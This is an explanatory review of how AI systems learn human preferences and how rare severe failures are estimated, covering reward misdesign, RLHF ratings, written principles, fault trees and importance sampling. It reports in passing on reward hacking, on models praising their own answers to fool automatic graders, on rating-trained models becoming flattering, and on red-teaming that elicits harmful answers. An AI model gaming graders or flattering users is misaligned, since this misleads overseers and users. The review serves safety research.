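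Until someone runs such tests, people can keep a record of what they wanted before they saw any examples. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write detailed criteria first and, if possible, review them after reading some answers. A dietitian with both versions can then check the reason for each change, much as someone seeking reflective equilibrium would. Seeing an answer recommend a harmful diet is a good reason to add a rule, but liking an answer's bullet points may not be.

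## What happens when AI systems learn from judgments of particular responses?

A developer who wants a language model to give good dietary advice can train it on a dietitian's written criteria or on her judgments of particular answers. Developers have tried both, and researchers have begun to test how much of what people want each method conveys to the model.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that score highly under a rule called the reward function. A developer who writes this rule by hand is stating a general preference in code. Google DeepMind (2020) describes programs that exploit loopholes in such rules instead of achieving the intended result, and attributes this to badly specified tasks rather than to the learning algorithm.

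Some aims are also very hard to write down as rules. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of teaching a program to do a backflip. Most people can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip, but few could define one in terms of joint angles and speeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short clips and trained a program to infer the reward function from their choices. Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots.

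### Errors in hand-written rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to train a program to feed itself in a small grid. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the program could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The goal was for it to eat as often as possible in 200 steps. Although the task was simple and the experts knew what counted as success, 53% wrote reward functions that encouraged significantly different behaviour.

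The experts typically scored each situation by how good it was compared with the others, but a learning algorithm adds up the scores over time. In an invented example, a designer gives 1 point for each step on which the program is fed and not thirsty, 0.8 if it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 if it is both hungry and thirsty. This ranking is sensible. But suppose that the food is six steps from the water and the program can eat for ten steps before it gets thirsty:

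| What the program does for 22 steps | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the food, eats, and walks back thirsty | 6 × 0.8 + 10 × 1 + 6 × 0 | 14.8 |
| Stays by the water, thirsty a tenth of the time | 22 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 15.8 |

The program earns more by never eating.

The experts had a correct general statement of the aim and made these errors when turning it into numbers, so the errors don't show that they were unsure what they wanted. Awarding one point for each step on which the program is fed, and nothing otherwise, would have matched the aim exactly. But programs often learn slowly from such a sparse reward, so designers add points for progress, such as drinking.

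Designers usually adjust these points by trial and error. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight self-driving publications whose researchers described their design process. In the feeding task, 68% of the experts produced a reward function that worked less well with algorithms or settings other than their own. They had fitted it too closely to what they tested, as a tenant might fit revised criteria too closely to the first ten flats.

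A designer can also check a written reward function against people's judgments of cases. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents a measure of how well the two agree, but warns that this measure could mislead designers if the judgments don't reflect what people believe.

### Learning the reward from choices

A developer who uses comparisons trains a second program, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts people's choices. The usual formula is:

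P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Conjoint analysts use the same formula, written differently, for choices between products. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and people should choose A about 82% of the time.

The error on each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. The error is −ln(0.82), or about 0.2, if the person chooses A, and −ln(0.18), or about 1.7, if they choose B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total error. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original way of writing.

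Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. A high score means people would probably choose an answer over the alternatives, which may all be bad. The formula also treats different kinds of disagreement alike. If 82 out of 100 people choose A over B, A scores 1.5 higher than B, whether everyone was slightly unsure or 82 people strongly preferred A and 18 strongly preferred B.

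### What people's comparisons express

The formula for a pair of clips needs a score for each clip, which researchers have usually calculated by adding up the rewards the program earns during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider how well the program is acting and where it will end up. They illustrate this with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape.

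They propose using regret, which measures how far the program's actions fall short of the best it could have done. When chance plays no part, the formula is:

regret = best possible total from the start − (rewards during the clip + best possible total from the end)

With some invented numbers, the two clips compare like this:

| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total from the start | 0 | −5 |
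| Rewards during the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Best possible total from the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 | −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0 |

The car that is about to crash scores better than the one that escapes on the sum of rewards, but worse on regret. Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons in a simulated grid and found that regret predicted them better than the sum of rewards did. Programs trained on reward functions inferred using regret also behaved more as people wanted.

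A developer can therefore infer the wrong general preference from sensible choices. Someone who prefers the clip with the scrape doesn't like scrapes, but a formula that considers only what happens during the clip could imply that they do. A weakness of the regret formula is that it assumes people can recognise a good decision. The two formulas give the same result if both clips start from the same situation and run to the end, and chance plays no part. Two complete answers to the same question come close to meeting these conditions, unless the conversation continues.

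### Stated priorities and 29,347 ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people said they wanted from AI with how they rated its answers. This working paper uses late-2023 data from PRISM, a public dataset, so the language models are old. The 1,396 people in the analysis first rated the importance of seven attributes, such as factuality, creativity and safety, and then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models answered the same prompt, and the person rated each answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 ratings.

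People rated most of the attributes as important. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100 and factuality 89. The lowest average was 54, for reflecting the person's own values. Chen and colleagues therefore focused on relative priorities, meaning how far a person rated an attribute above or below their own average rating.

The survey had no question about length, but of the twelve text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, after controlling for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points per standard deviation, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. PRISM's designers had told the models to keep their answers under 50 words, so people were not comparing very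 short answers with very long ones.

Whether people's priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. They tried three measures:

| Measure | How it works for factuality | Average link with priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Counts numbers and capitalised words in the answer | 0.08 |
| Lens composite | Combines all twelve text features, giving more weight to those that best predict how factual people find an answer | 0.42 |
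| Model profile | Averages other people's ratings of how factual they found the model's answers | 0.93 |

The last column shows how much more weight an attribute had in someone's ratings if they gave it a priority one standard deviation higher. For text proxies, the figure in the planned test was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, so there was no clear relationship. There was a clear relationship for model profiles, where people who said they cared especially about factuality tended to give higher ratings to models that other people found factual.

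Suppose a tenant says that quiet matters a lot to them. An analyst may find no sign of this in the tenant's choices if they measure quiet by the distance to the nearest main road, but may find it easily if they ask other visitors how quiet each flat seemed. The text proxy for factuality seems to have been a similarly poor measure. It was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer (0.01 on a standardised scale), and the answer's length had a stronger association (0.09). The weak result for text proxies is therefore poor evidence that people don't know what they want.

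The model profiles have problems too. Models that people thought good on one attribute usually seemed good on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92. When the researchers removed this general impression of quality, the link between profiles and priorities fell to 0.29 but remained statistically significant. When they deliberately matched priorities with the wrong attributes, the link averaged −0.06. Some of the profiles' advantage may come from averaging many people's impressions, which reduces noise. The comparison between the three measures was exploratory, so it needs repeating on new data.

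### Asking for a shorter answer

Participants could also write comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched the comments for requests about length and found that 7% of people had asked for a shorter answer at least once and 24% for a longer one. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. The same was true when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't detectably predict how much weight they gave length.

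By this estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give length about 6 points less weight than someone who never asked, roughly enough to cancel length's average effect. But this is a considerable extrapolation because so few people asked for shorter answers. The search also missed about four-fifths of the requests and included some false positives.

A request for shorter answers is also a general preference statement, and it predicted ratings better than the survey priorities did. Unlike those priorities, it was about something concrete, and people made it after reading some answers. The study can't show which difference mattered. A developer could find out by asking some people what length they prefer before they read any answers, and asking others afterwards.

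People also rated how much each attribute influenced their choice of answer. These ratings closely matched their impressions of the answer but were only weakly related to its measurable features. Someone may sincerely say that they chose an answer because it was informative, without noticing that its length helped make it seem so. The shoppers similarly didn't mention position when they explained their choice of stockings, although a longer answer may really be more informative.

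### Whether individual ratings help

Individual tastes also differed, but developers would have trouble measuring them. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people placed on length averaged 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. But when the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weight from each half, the two estimates were almost unrelated, so six conversations were too few to identify the people who prefer shorter answers.

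Information about individuals improved predictions very little. A model based on everyone's ratings put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. The most useful kind of personal information, people's comments on other conversations, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better statistical model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested the same idea by training language models on the ratings. They invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which:

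- an ordinary language model
- a model with a written description of the person in its instructions
- a model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings
- a model trained on those ratings that also learned from each person's own

People preferred both models trained on ratings to the other two, but training on each person's own ratings helped only slightly more. This suggests that judgments of particular responses conveyed more than a written description did, although most of the benefit came from preferences that people shared.

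As a side effect, training on the ratings made the models wordier and more inclined to flatter users, agree with them, and seek a relationship with them. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, but a rating made within an hour can't show how someone will feel after months of flattery. Kirk and colleagues worry about their long-term effects.

The same participants were more favourable to systems that ask people for their preferences or judgments than to ones that infer preferences from demographics or past chats. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4o, simulate each participant in a copy of the experiment. It reproduced the overall ranking of the four models but predicted individual judgments poorly. That weakness matters because developers often test personalised systems on simulated users.

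Stated preferences also explained little of people's choices in *LiteraryTaste*, a 2025 study by Chung and colleagues that Chen and colleagues describe. Sixty readers reported their reading preferences and then chose one creative text from each of 100 pairs. Each reader made far more judgments than a PRISM participant, so a shortage of judgments seems less likely to explain the weak link. But the way the researchers measured preferences could have hidden a connection, as the text proxies did in PRISM.

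### How much written principles leave open

Developers can also write down principles and have a language model judge which of two answers follows them better, as Anthropic did in a method called Constitutional AI. Such principles often leave the decision to whoever applies them. For example, if someone has a headache, "take an aspirin" may be the more helpful answer, but "see a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts.

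In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often principles conflict over which of two answers is better. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and two datasets of human comparisons about safety. For each pair of answers, they had GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the other pairs, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either answer.

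When principles conflicted, the human annotators in one dataset tended to favor rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism over being helpful and protecting free speech. But they didn't favor any principle every time, so a fixed ranking would not have reproduced their choices. Like Hart's rulemakers with the toy car, the annotators settled conflicts case by case, but nobody recorded their reasons.

Even when the principles agreed, the annotators chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The annotators did not work from this list, so they may have cared about something it omits. GPT-4o may also have misapplied the principles. When choosing between the answers directly, GPT-4o went against its own reading of the principles less than 1% of the time, but another language model, Claude 3.5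 Sonnet, did so 9.3% of the time in the first dataset.

Training also failed to preserve the annotators' priorities. A reward model trained on the first dataset ranked 14% of pairs of principles in the opposite order to the annotators. A language model trained with this kind of reward model reversed 71% of pairs, slightly more than before the training. But the researchers tested the language model by asking it to compare answers, and a model might learn to write better answers without becoming a better judge of them.

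### Recovering principles from people's choices

If people's comparisons reflect general principles, it should be possible to infer the principles from their choices. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They had language models read people's choices between AI answers, propose principles to explain them, and use those principles to predict other choices. The predictions were right 64.5% of the time on average across three datasets and six models, compared with 50% for guessing. People's inconsistency limits how high this figure could go, but the researchers didn't measure that limit.

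A list of principles doesn't include a rule for combining them. If three principles, about brevity, tone and layout, favour answer A and one about accuracy favours answer B, a majority vote picks A, but a rule that puts accuracy first picks B. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model's choices with a majority vote over the same principles, and the two matched only 73% of the time.

Language models also interpreted the principles differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured roughly 72% of the time. The same model asked twice gave the same judgment about 80% of the time, so random variation can't account for all of the disagreement between models.

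The researchers then removed weak principles and had a model rewrite others based on where they had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the language model judge and the majority vote rose to 78%, and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.6%. The judge's accuracy rose by only one point, to 65.5%. Some of its accuracy with the first list may have come from its own preferences filling gaps in the principles.

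Examples can also reveal what a list of criteria omits. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The written criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky, so an answer that adds an irrelevant fact about acids still gets full marks. Other researchers found that models in training began to praise their own answers as highly relevant, which could fool an automatic grader.

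Rezaei and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI, had a language model compare pairs of answers during training and turn the differences into new criteria. Results improved by up to 8% over training with fixed criteria. They also prove that the possible error in each training step is proportional to the total weight of the criteria that are part of the true reward but missing from the list. This is a form of *criteria drift*, but no person chose the new criteria, so the drift doesn't reflect a change in anyone's preferences.

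### What ratings and principles fail to convey

Suppose someone gives 85 points to a long answer about their diet and 60 to a short one. They may have wanted the extra detail, or the length may have made the answer seem more careful than it was. The scores don't show which explanation is right, or whether the person would still prefer the long answer after noticing the effect of its length. A developer who trains a chatbot on many such ratings may make its answers longer without making them better.

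The principle "be informative" expresses what the person values but leaves open when an answer becomes too long and whether to mention a rare side effect that will frighten an anxious patient. Whoever applies the principle has to decide, and Clifford and colleagues show that different language models often apply it differently.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that better data about preferences would not be enough, because people construct preferences from reasons and values and can't always trade one value against another as a single score requires. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. The standards would also be general, so someone would still have to work out what they mean in a particular conversation.

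Developers can use each method to check the other. They could show people answers of equal length to see whether their preference holds, ask them how long they want answers to be, and ask them to judge pairs of answers on which the written principles conflict. These checks would catch many ordinary misunderstandings, but not a rare, harmful answer that nobody has rated or thought to forbid.

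## Can a set of scenarios reveal rare but severe outcomes?

A set of scenarios can reveal a rare disaster only if it includes that disaster, and the chance of that depends on the method for choosing cases. A harmful answer can't affect a reward model if nobody has rated it, and a panel can't object to an outcome it hasn't seen. How people weigh a rare disaster once they know of it is a separate question.

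Suppose a pharmacy is thinking of renewing repeat prescriptions automatically, with no check by a pharmacist. In 999 cases out of 1,000 this gains 1 unit, because it saves everyone a few minutes. In the remaining case, the patient has a condition or a new medicine that makes the renewed drug dangerous, and the policy loses 10,000 units. With these invented numbers, the expected value per case is:

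0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = 0.999 − 10 ≈ −9

The pharmacy should clearly reject the policy. To evaluate it, the pharmacy draws past renewals at random, works out what would have happened in each under the policy, and asks a panel to judge the results.

### The chance of missing the loss

If an outcome has probability p, a single random case has probability 1 − p of not including it, and n independent cases have probability (1 − p)ⁿ of all not including it. The pharmacy's loss has probability 0.001, so the probability that a set of 100 cases doesn't include it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

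About nine panels in ten would therefore see 100 small gains and no loss. They could judge every case perfectly and still recommend a policy that loses 9 units on average. A panel that saw the loss once would get an average of (99 − 10,000) ÷ 100, or about −99, which is eleven times the true average loss. The average across a great many panels would be right, but no single panel's estimate would be close to it.

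To have a 95% chance of including the loss, the pharmacy needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. With p = 0.001, n must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999), which rounds up to 2,995 cases.

If we weight each outcome by its probability and size, the gains contribute about 1 unit per case and the loss contributes 10. A set without the loss therefore covers only about 9% of the total weight, even though it represents 99.9% of cases.

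The formula also assumes the draws are independent. If the 100 files came from ten care homes, and the danger affected either everyone in a home or nobody, the files would amount to only ten independent draws, and the pharmacy would miss the danger 99% of the time.

### What a clean record shows

The same formula also gives an upper 95% limit on the failure rate p when no failure has occurred in n independent cases. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 100 cases, the limit is about 3%.

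Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley and present it for use with series of more than 30 patients. For smaller series, the exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a test with no failures in 20 components, for which the exact limit is 13.9% and the rule of three would give 15%.

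| Cases drawn | Chance of missing the pharmacy's loss | Upper 95% limit if no loss appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 90% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 5% | 0.1% |

The limit of 3% means that if the failure rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of sets of 100 cases would be free of failures. It doesn't mean that the rate is probably near 3%.

For the pharmacy, an upper limit of 3% is almost useless, because the policy is worthwhile only if the loss occurs in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 cases. By the rule of three, the pharmacy would need about 30,000 cases without a loss to be 95% confident of that, ten times as many as it needs for a good chance of seeing the loss at least once.

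A clean set of 100 is also weak evidence of safety because it's nearly as likely under the dangerous policy as under a perfectly safe one. Someone who initially thought the policy was equally likely to be safe or dangerous should lower the chance of danger only from 50% to 47.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI system. For any fixed maximum number of trials and standard of evidence, there is a harm rate below which a clean result can't meet the standard, however varied the prompts are.

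The rate depends on what counts as harm, and a stricter judge who also flags borderline answers will count more answers as harmful. The pharmacy could similarly count every renewal for a patient who has recently started another medicine. If these make up 1% of files, a set of 100 files has a 63% chance of including at least one. But the pharmacy would then have to work out how often these renewals lead to real harm.

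The rule of three can also be too cautious. Suppose an operation could go wrong in three separate ways and none has happened in 100 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 3% for each, and adding these gives 9%. But since none of the 100 patients had any of the complications, the limit for all three together is also 3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds like this when analysts combine probabilities. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what is already known about the risk and updating it with the new cases. Otherwise a surgeon might reject a new technique with no deaths in 100 patients in favour of an old one that kills 1% of them, just because the new technique's upper limit is 3%.

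### Cases that people think up

These calculations apply to random draws, but most scenario sets contain cases that somebody invented or remembered. Such a set will include the dangerous case, however rare, if somebody thinks of it. If nobody does, writing more scenarios may not help, because the same people would be inventing them.

People tend to imagine what they have already seen. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) quote Kates's finding that people who managed property on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. Even extensive experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. According to Slovic and colleagues, about 1 new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled. At that rate, an engineer who had worked on 50 dams would have an 85% chance of never having seen a failure.

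News reports tell people about some events they haven't experienced, but favour dramatic ones. The two American newspapers that the paper describes ran over three times as many articles about deaths from accidents as about deaths from disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many people. A group inventing scenarios for a health policy might therefore include a tornado and leave out diabetes.

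Past cases can also mislead because a policy changes what happens next. Dams and levees make floods rarer, so people feel safe and build on the flood plain. Slovic and colleagues cite evidence that the average yearly loss has sometimes ended up larger than before the dams. An analyst who drew cases from before the dam, however many, would miss nearly all the houses that the next flood will destroy.

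### Missing branches

People might still use a list sensibly if they could tell that it was incomplete. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that groups the ways something can go wrong into branches, for a car that fails to start. College students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, including one for "all other problems".

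Some students saw the full tree, with six named branches, while others saw a pruned tree with three. The researchers told both groups in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Anyone who noticed the gaps in the pruned tree should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The researchers also gave the task to professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average.

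| | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 11% | – |
| Ignition | 14% | – | 25% | – |
| Mischief | 5% | – | 3% | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |

Students with the pruned tree attributed 14% of failures to other problems, but the figure should have been 47%, judging by the answers to the full tree. They mostly attributed the missing failures to the branches they could see. Another group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, attributed 23% to other problems instead of 61%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

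The mechanics should have given 44% and gave 22%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as everyone else, which seems a little harsh, because the mechanics made about two-fifths of the adjustment they should have made, while the students with the same tree made about a sixth. With only 13 and 16 mechanics in the two groups, the difference may not mean much, but in a later experiment, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased, although they still didn't adjust fully.

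Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. The missing causes may simply not come to mind. People may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and might count a stolen battery under "battery" when the tree has no branch for mischief. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which would be a reasonable assumption in ordinary life. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was, and had people list causes and sort them into branches as separate tasks. They concluded that estimates of this kind are broadly vulnerable to what comes to mind, and that uncertainty about the branches can add to the problem.

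None of the causes in these experiments was rare. The three missing branches accounted for 39% of failures by the students' own estimates, and many of the students must have been in a car that wouldn't start. People seem unlikely to do better at noticing that a cause is missing when it accounts for one failure in a thousand.

### Working backwards from the disaster

One remedy is to start with an unacceptable outcome and ask what could cause it. In *reverse stress testing*, banks assume that they have failed and look for events that could have caused the failure. Engineers also work backward when they draw fault trees. *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that they put the unwanted event at the top, identify its immediate causes, and then find the causes of each of those until the tree is detailed enough.

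The pharmacy could start by imagining that a patient died because of a renewed prescription, then work backward to possible causes. The immediate cause might be the wrong dose, a reaction with another medicine, or a drug that no longer suits the patient. The reaction might happen because a hospital prescribed something new and nobody told the pharmacy. Working backward takes no longer to find this problem if it happens once in a million renewals than if it happens once in a thousand, whereas random sampling would take a thousand times as many files to find the rarer one.

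But the experiments with car failures show that people can look at a fault tree and not notice that half of it is missing. Designers also overlook how one failure leads to another. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Five systems that each fail independently 1 time in 100 will all fail together 1 time in 10 billion. But if a single fire can disable all five, the chance of losing them all is at least the chance of such a fire.

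Organisations may also not start looking for rare but severe outcomes until after a disaster. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that the agency had relied on largely qualitative methods, and saw the importance of fault trees and numerical risk assessment only after it lost the space shuttle Challenger. According to the handbook, the nuclear industry took up numerical risk assessment after the accident at Three Mile Island.

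### Searching for the worst case

An adversarial search instead works forwards from the cases. Someone tries to construct a case that makes the policy fail and uses each near miss to design the next attempt. AI developers call this red-teaming, and they often use one program to attack another.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that such searches may find failures so rare that they would never occur in practice. For example, a pharmacist trying to break the policy might invent a patient with nine prescriptions and four allergies who has just moved house, and no such patient may exist. A search can also miss real failures if it looks in the wrong place, or if it keeps refining one kind of attack when a different kind would have worked.

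An adversarial search is therefore a good way to show that a disaster is possible, but it doesn't show how often to expect one. The pharmacy needs to know the frequency, because the policy is harmful if the loss happens once in 1,000 cases and worthwhile if it happens once in 100,000.

### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

*Importance sampling* estimates how often severe outcomes occur. The analyst draws risky cases more often than they occur in reality, then gives each one less weight to compensate. If a case has probability p in reality and the analyst draws it with probability q, its weight is p/q.

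Suppose 1% of the pharmacy's files belong to patients who recently started another medicine, and that all the dangerous renewals are among them. Since 0.1% of all renewals are dangerous, 1 in 10 of this group must be. The analyst draws 100 files, each with an even chance of coming from this group or from everyone else. In a typical draw, the results might be:

| | Files drawn | Weight | Value per case | Contribution |
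|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 50 | 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 | +1 | +99 |
| New medicine, no harm | 45 | 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 | +1 | +0.9 |
| New medicine, harm | 5 | 0.02 | −10,000 | −1,000 |

The contributions add up to −900.1. Dividing by 100 gives −9.0 per case, which is the right answer. The estimate is still rough, since it would be about −7 with four harmful cases and −11 with six. But the chance of drawing no harmful cases is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, instead of 90%.

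The analyst has to know which patients to oversample. Suppose a second danger, equally common and harmful, affects patients whose kidneys have begun to fail and who haven't started any new medicine. A plain random set of 100 files has a 9.5% chance of including one of them. Oversampling for the known danger lowers that chance to 4.9%, because half the files in the importance sample come from the new-medicine group. The weights also depend on the real frequencies. If 2% of patients had started a new medicine, but the analyst thought it was 1%, the estimate would count only half the harm.

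Researchers have begun to use importance sampling on language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew more of the inputs likely to produce a particular rare output and reweighted the results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model by changing its internal activity, sampling answers from that version, and reweighting them to match the original. This takes fewer samples than sampling the original until it produces something harmful.

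Knowing where to look is still difficult. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that Wu and Hilton's approach needs retuning for each behaviour. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) always samples from the original model instead of building a separate distribution. It uses more of its computation to continue the partly written answers that seem most likely to turn out badly, so the analyst must still be able to tell which those are.

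### Extrapolating from small risks

Testing realistic cases isn't enough when a system will face far more cases than anyone can test. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries, a test with 1,000 queries will miss the problem 99.9% of the time, but a billion queries will produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. OpenAI estimates how common behaviours are by simulating how people will use a model, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), these simulations become less informative as the behaviours get rarer.

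Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. Their method relies on a language model's answers to the same query varying from one attempt to the next. A query that the model refuses once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer another time. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they get a number for each query in a test even if all the answers were harmless.

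They then look at how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of queries by ten has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its size. The method assumes that this proportion stays the same:

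| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 4 × 2/3 = 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 2.67 × 2/3 = 1.78 | 1.7% |

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest values in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maximums, gives some reason to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of their forecasts were about the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little computation. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes and models, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared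 with about 250 for a simpler method that extrapolates from typical queries. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

Small risks can add up over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they had started with, but real use may involve millions of times as many. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. People who want harmful answers change their approach when it fails, so later queries may differ from the test queries. The forecasts also depend on only ten values, which makes them sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends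 this idea by fine-tuning a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast from a small set of tasks.

Extrapolation only works if the ordinary cases give some warning of the severe one. A river that has come within a metre of its banks three times, for example, will probably flood one day. The pharmacy's records show no sign of the loss, because all 999 cases have a gain of exactly 1. To extrapolate, the pharmacy would first have to find something that varies, such as how close each patient came to a harmful dose.

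### Whether a rule does better

A rule applies to every case of a certain kind, including cases that nobody has sampled or imagined. If the pharmacy stops automatic renewals for anyone who has started another medicine, it gives up the gain in 1% of cases but avoids the loss, and the policy's value rises from −9 to +0.99 per case. The panel could have suggested this rule without reviewing any files if someone on it knew about drug interactions.

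That rule does not protect patients with failing kidneys. The pharmacy could instead forbid the outcome, with a rule such as "never renew a prescription that could seriously harm the patient". This covers kidney failure, drug interactions and causes that nobody has discovered yet. But the software that renews prescriptions must identify which ones could do harm, so someone still has to list the causes. People can state a rule about outcomes without foreseeing what causes them, but they often need to foresee at least some of the causes to apply it.

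Some rules avoid this problem by limiting the damage from any cause. If the builders at Browns Ferry had kept the cables of the cooling systems well apart, they would have reduced the danger from a fire, a flood or a careless electrician. The pharmacy could renew only one week's supply at a time. At a rate of one disaster in 1,000 cases, the policy is worthwhile as long as the disaster does less than 999 units of harm, whatever caused it. Such rules burden the safe cases too, since the 999 patients who were never in danger would also have to collect their medicine every week.

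Even these rules usually require someone to have thought of the kind of harm involved. A weekly limit helps against a slow overdose but not against a drug that is dangerous from the first tablet. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the insecticide DDT, which people used widely before scientists had considered its side effects. A rule against poisoning wildlife would have forbidden some of those effects, but nobody could have enforced it until they knew what DDT did. Introducing new chemicals slowly and watching for unexpected effects might have helped more, though people would still have had to watch the right things.

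There is little reason to think that people asked for general rules will list every danger. The branches of a fault tree are general categories, and both students and mechanics failed to notice when half of them were missing. The business students who listed their objectives also left out about half of what they later said mattered. But general statements have a clear advantage when a danger is rare but familiar. Most people on the pharmacy's panel would immediately say that the policy must not kill anyone, while nine out of ten random sets of 100 files would give them no reason to mention it.

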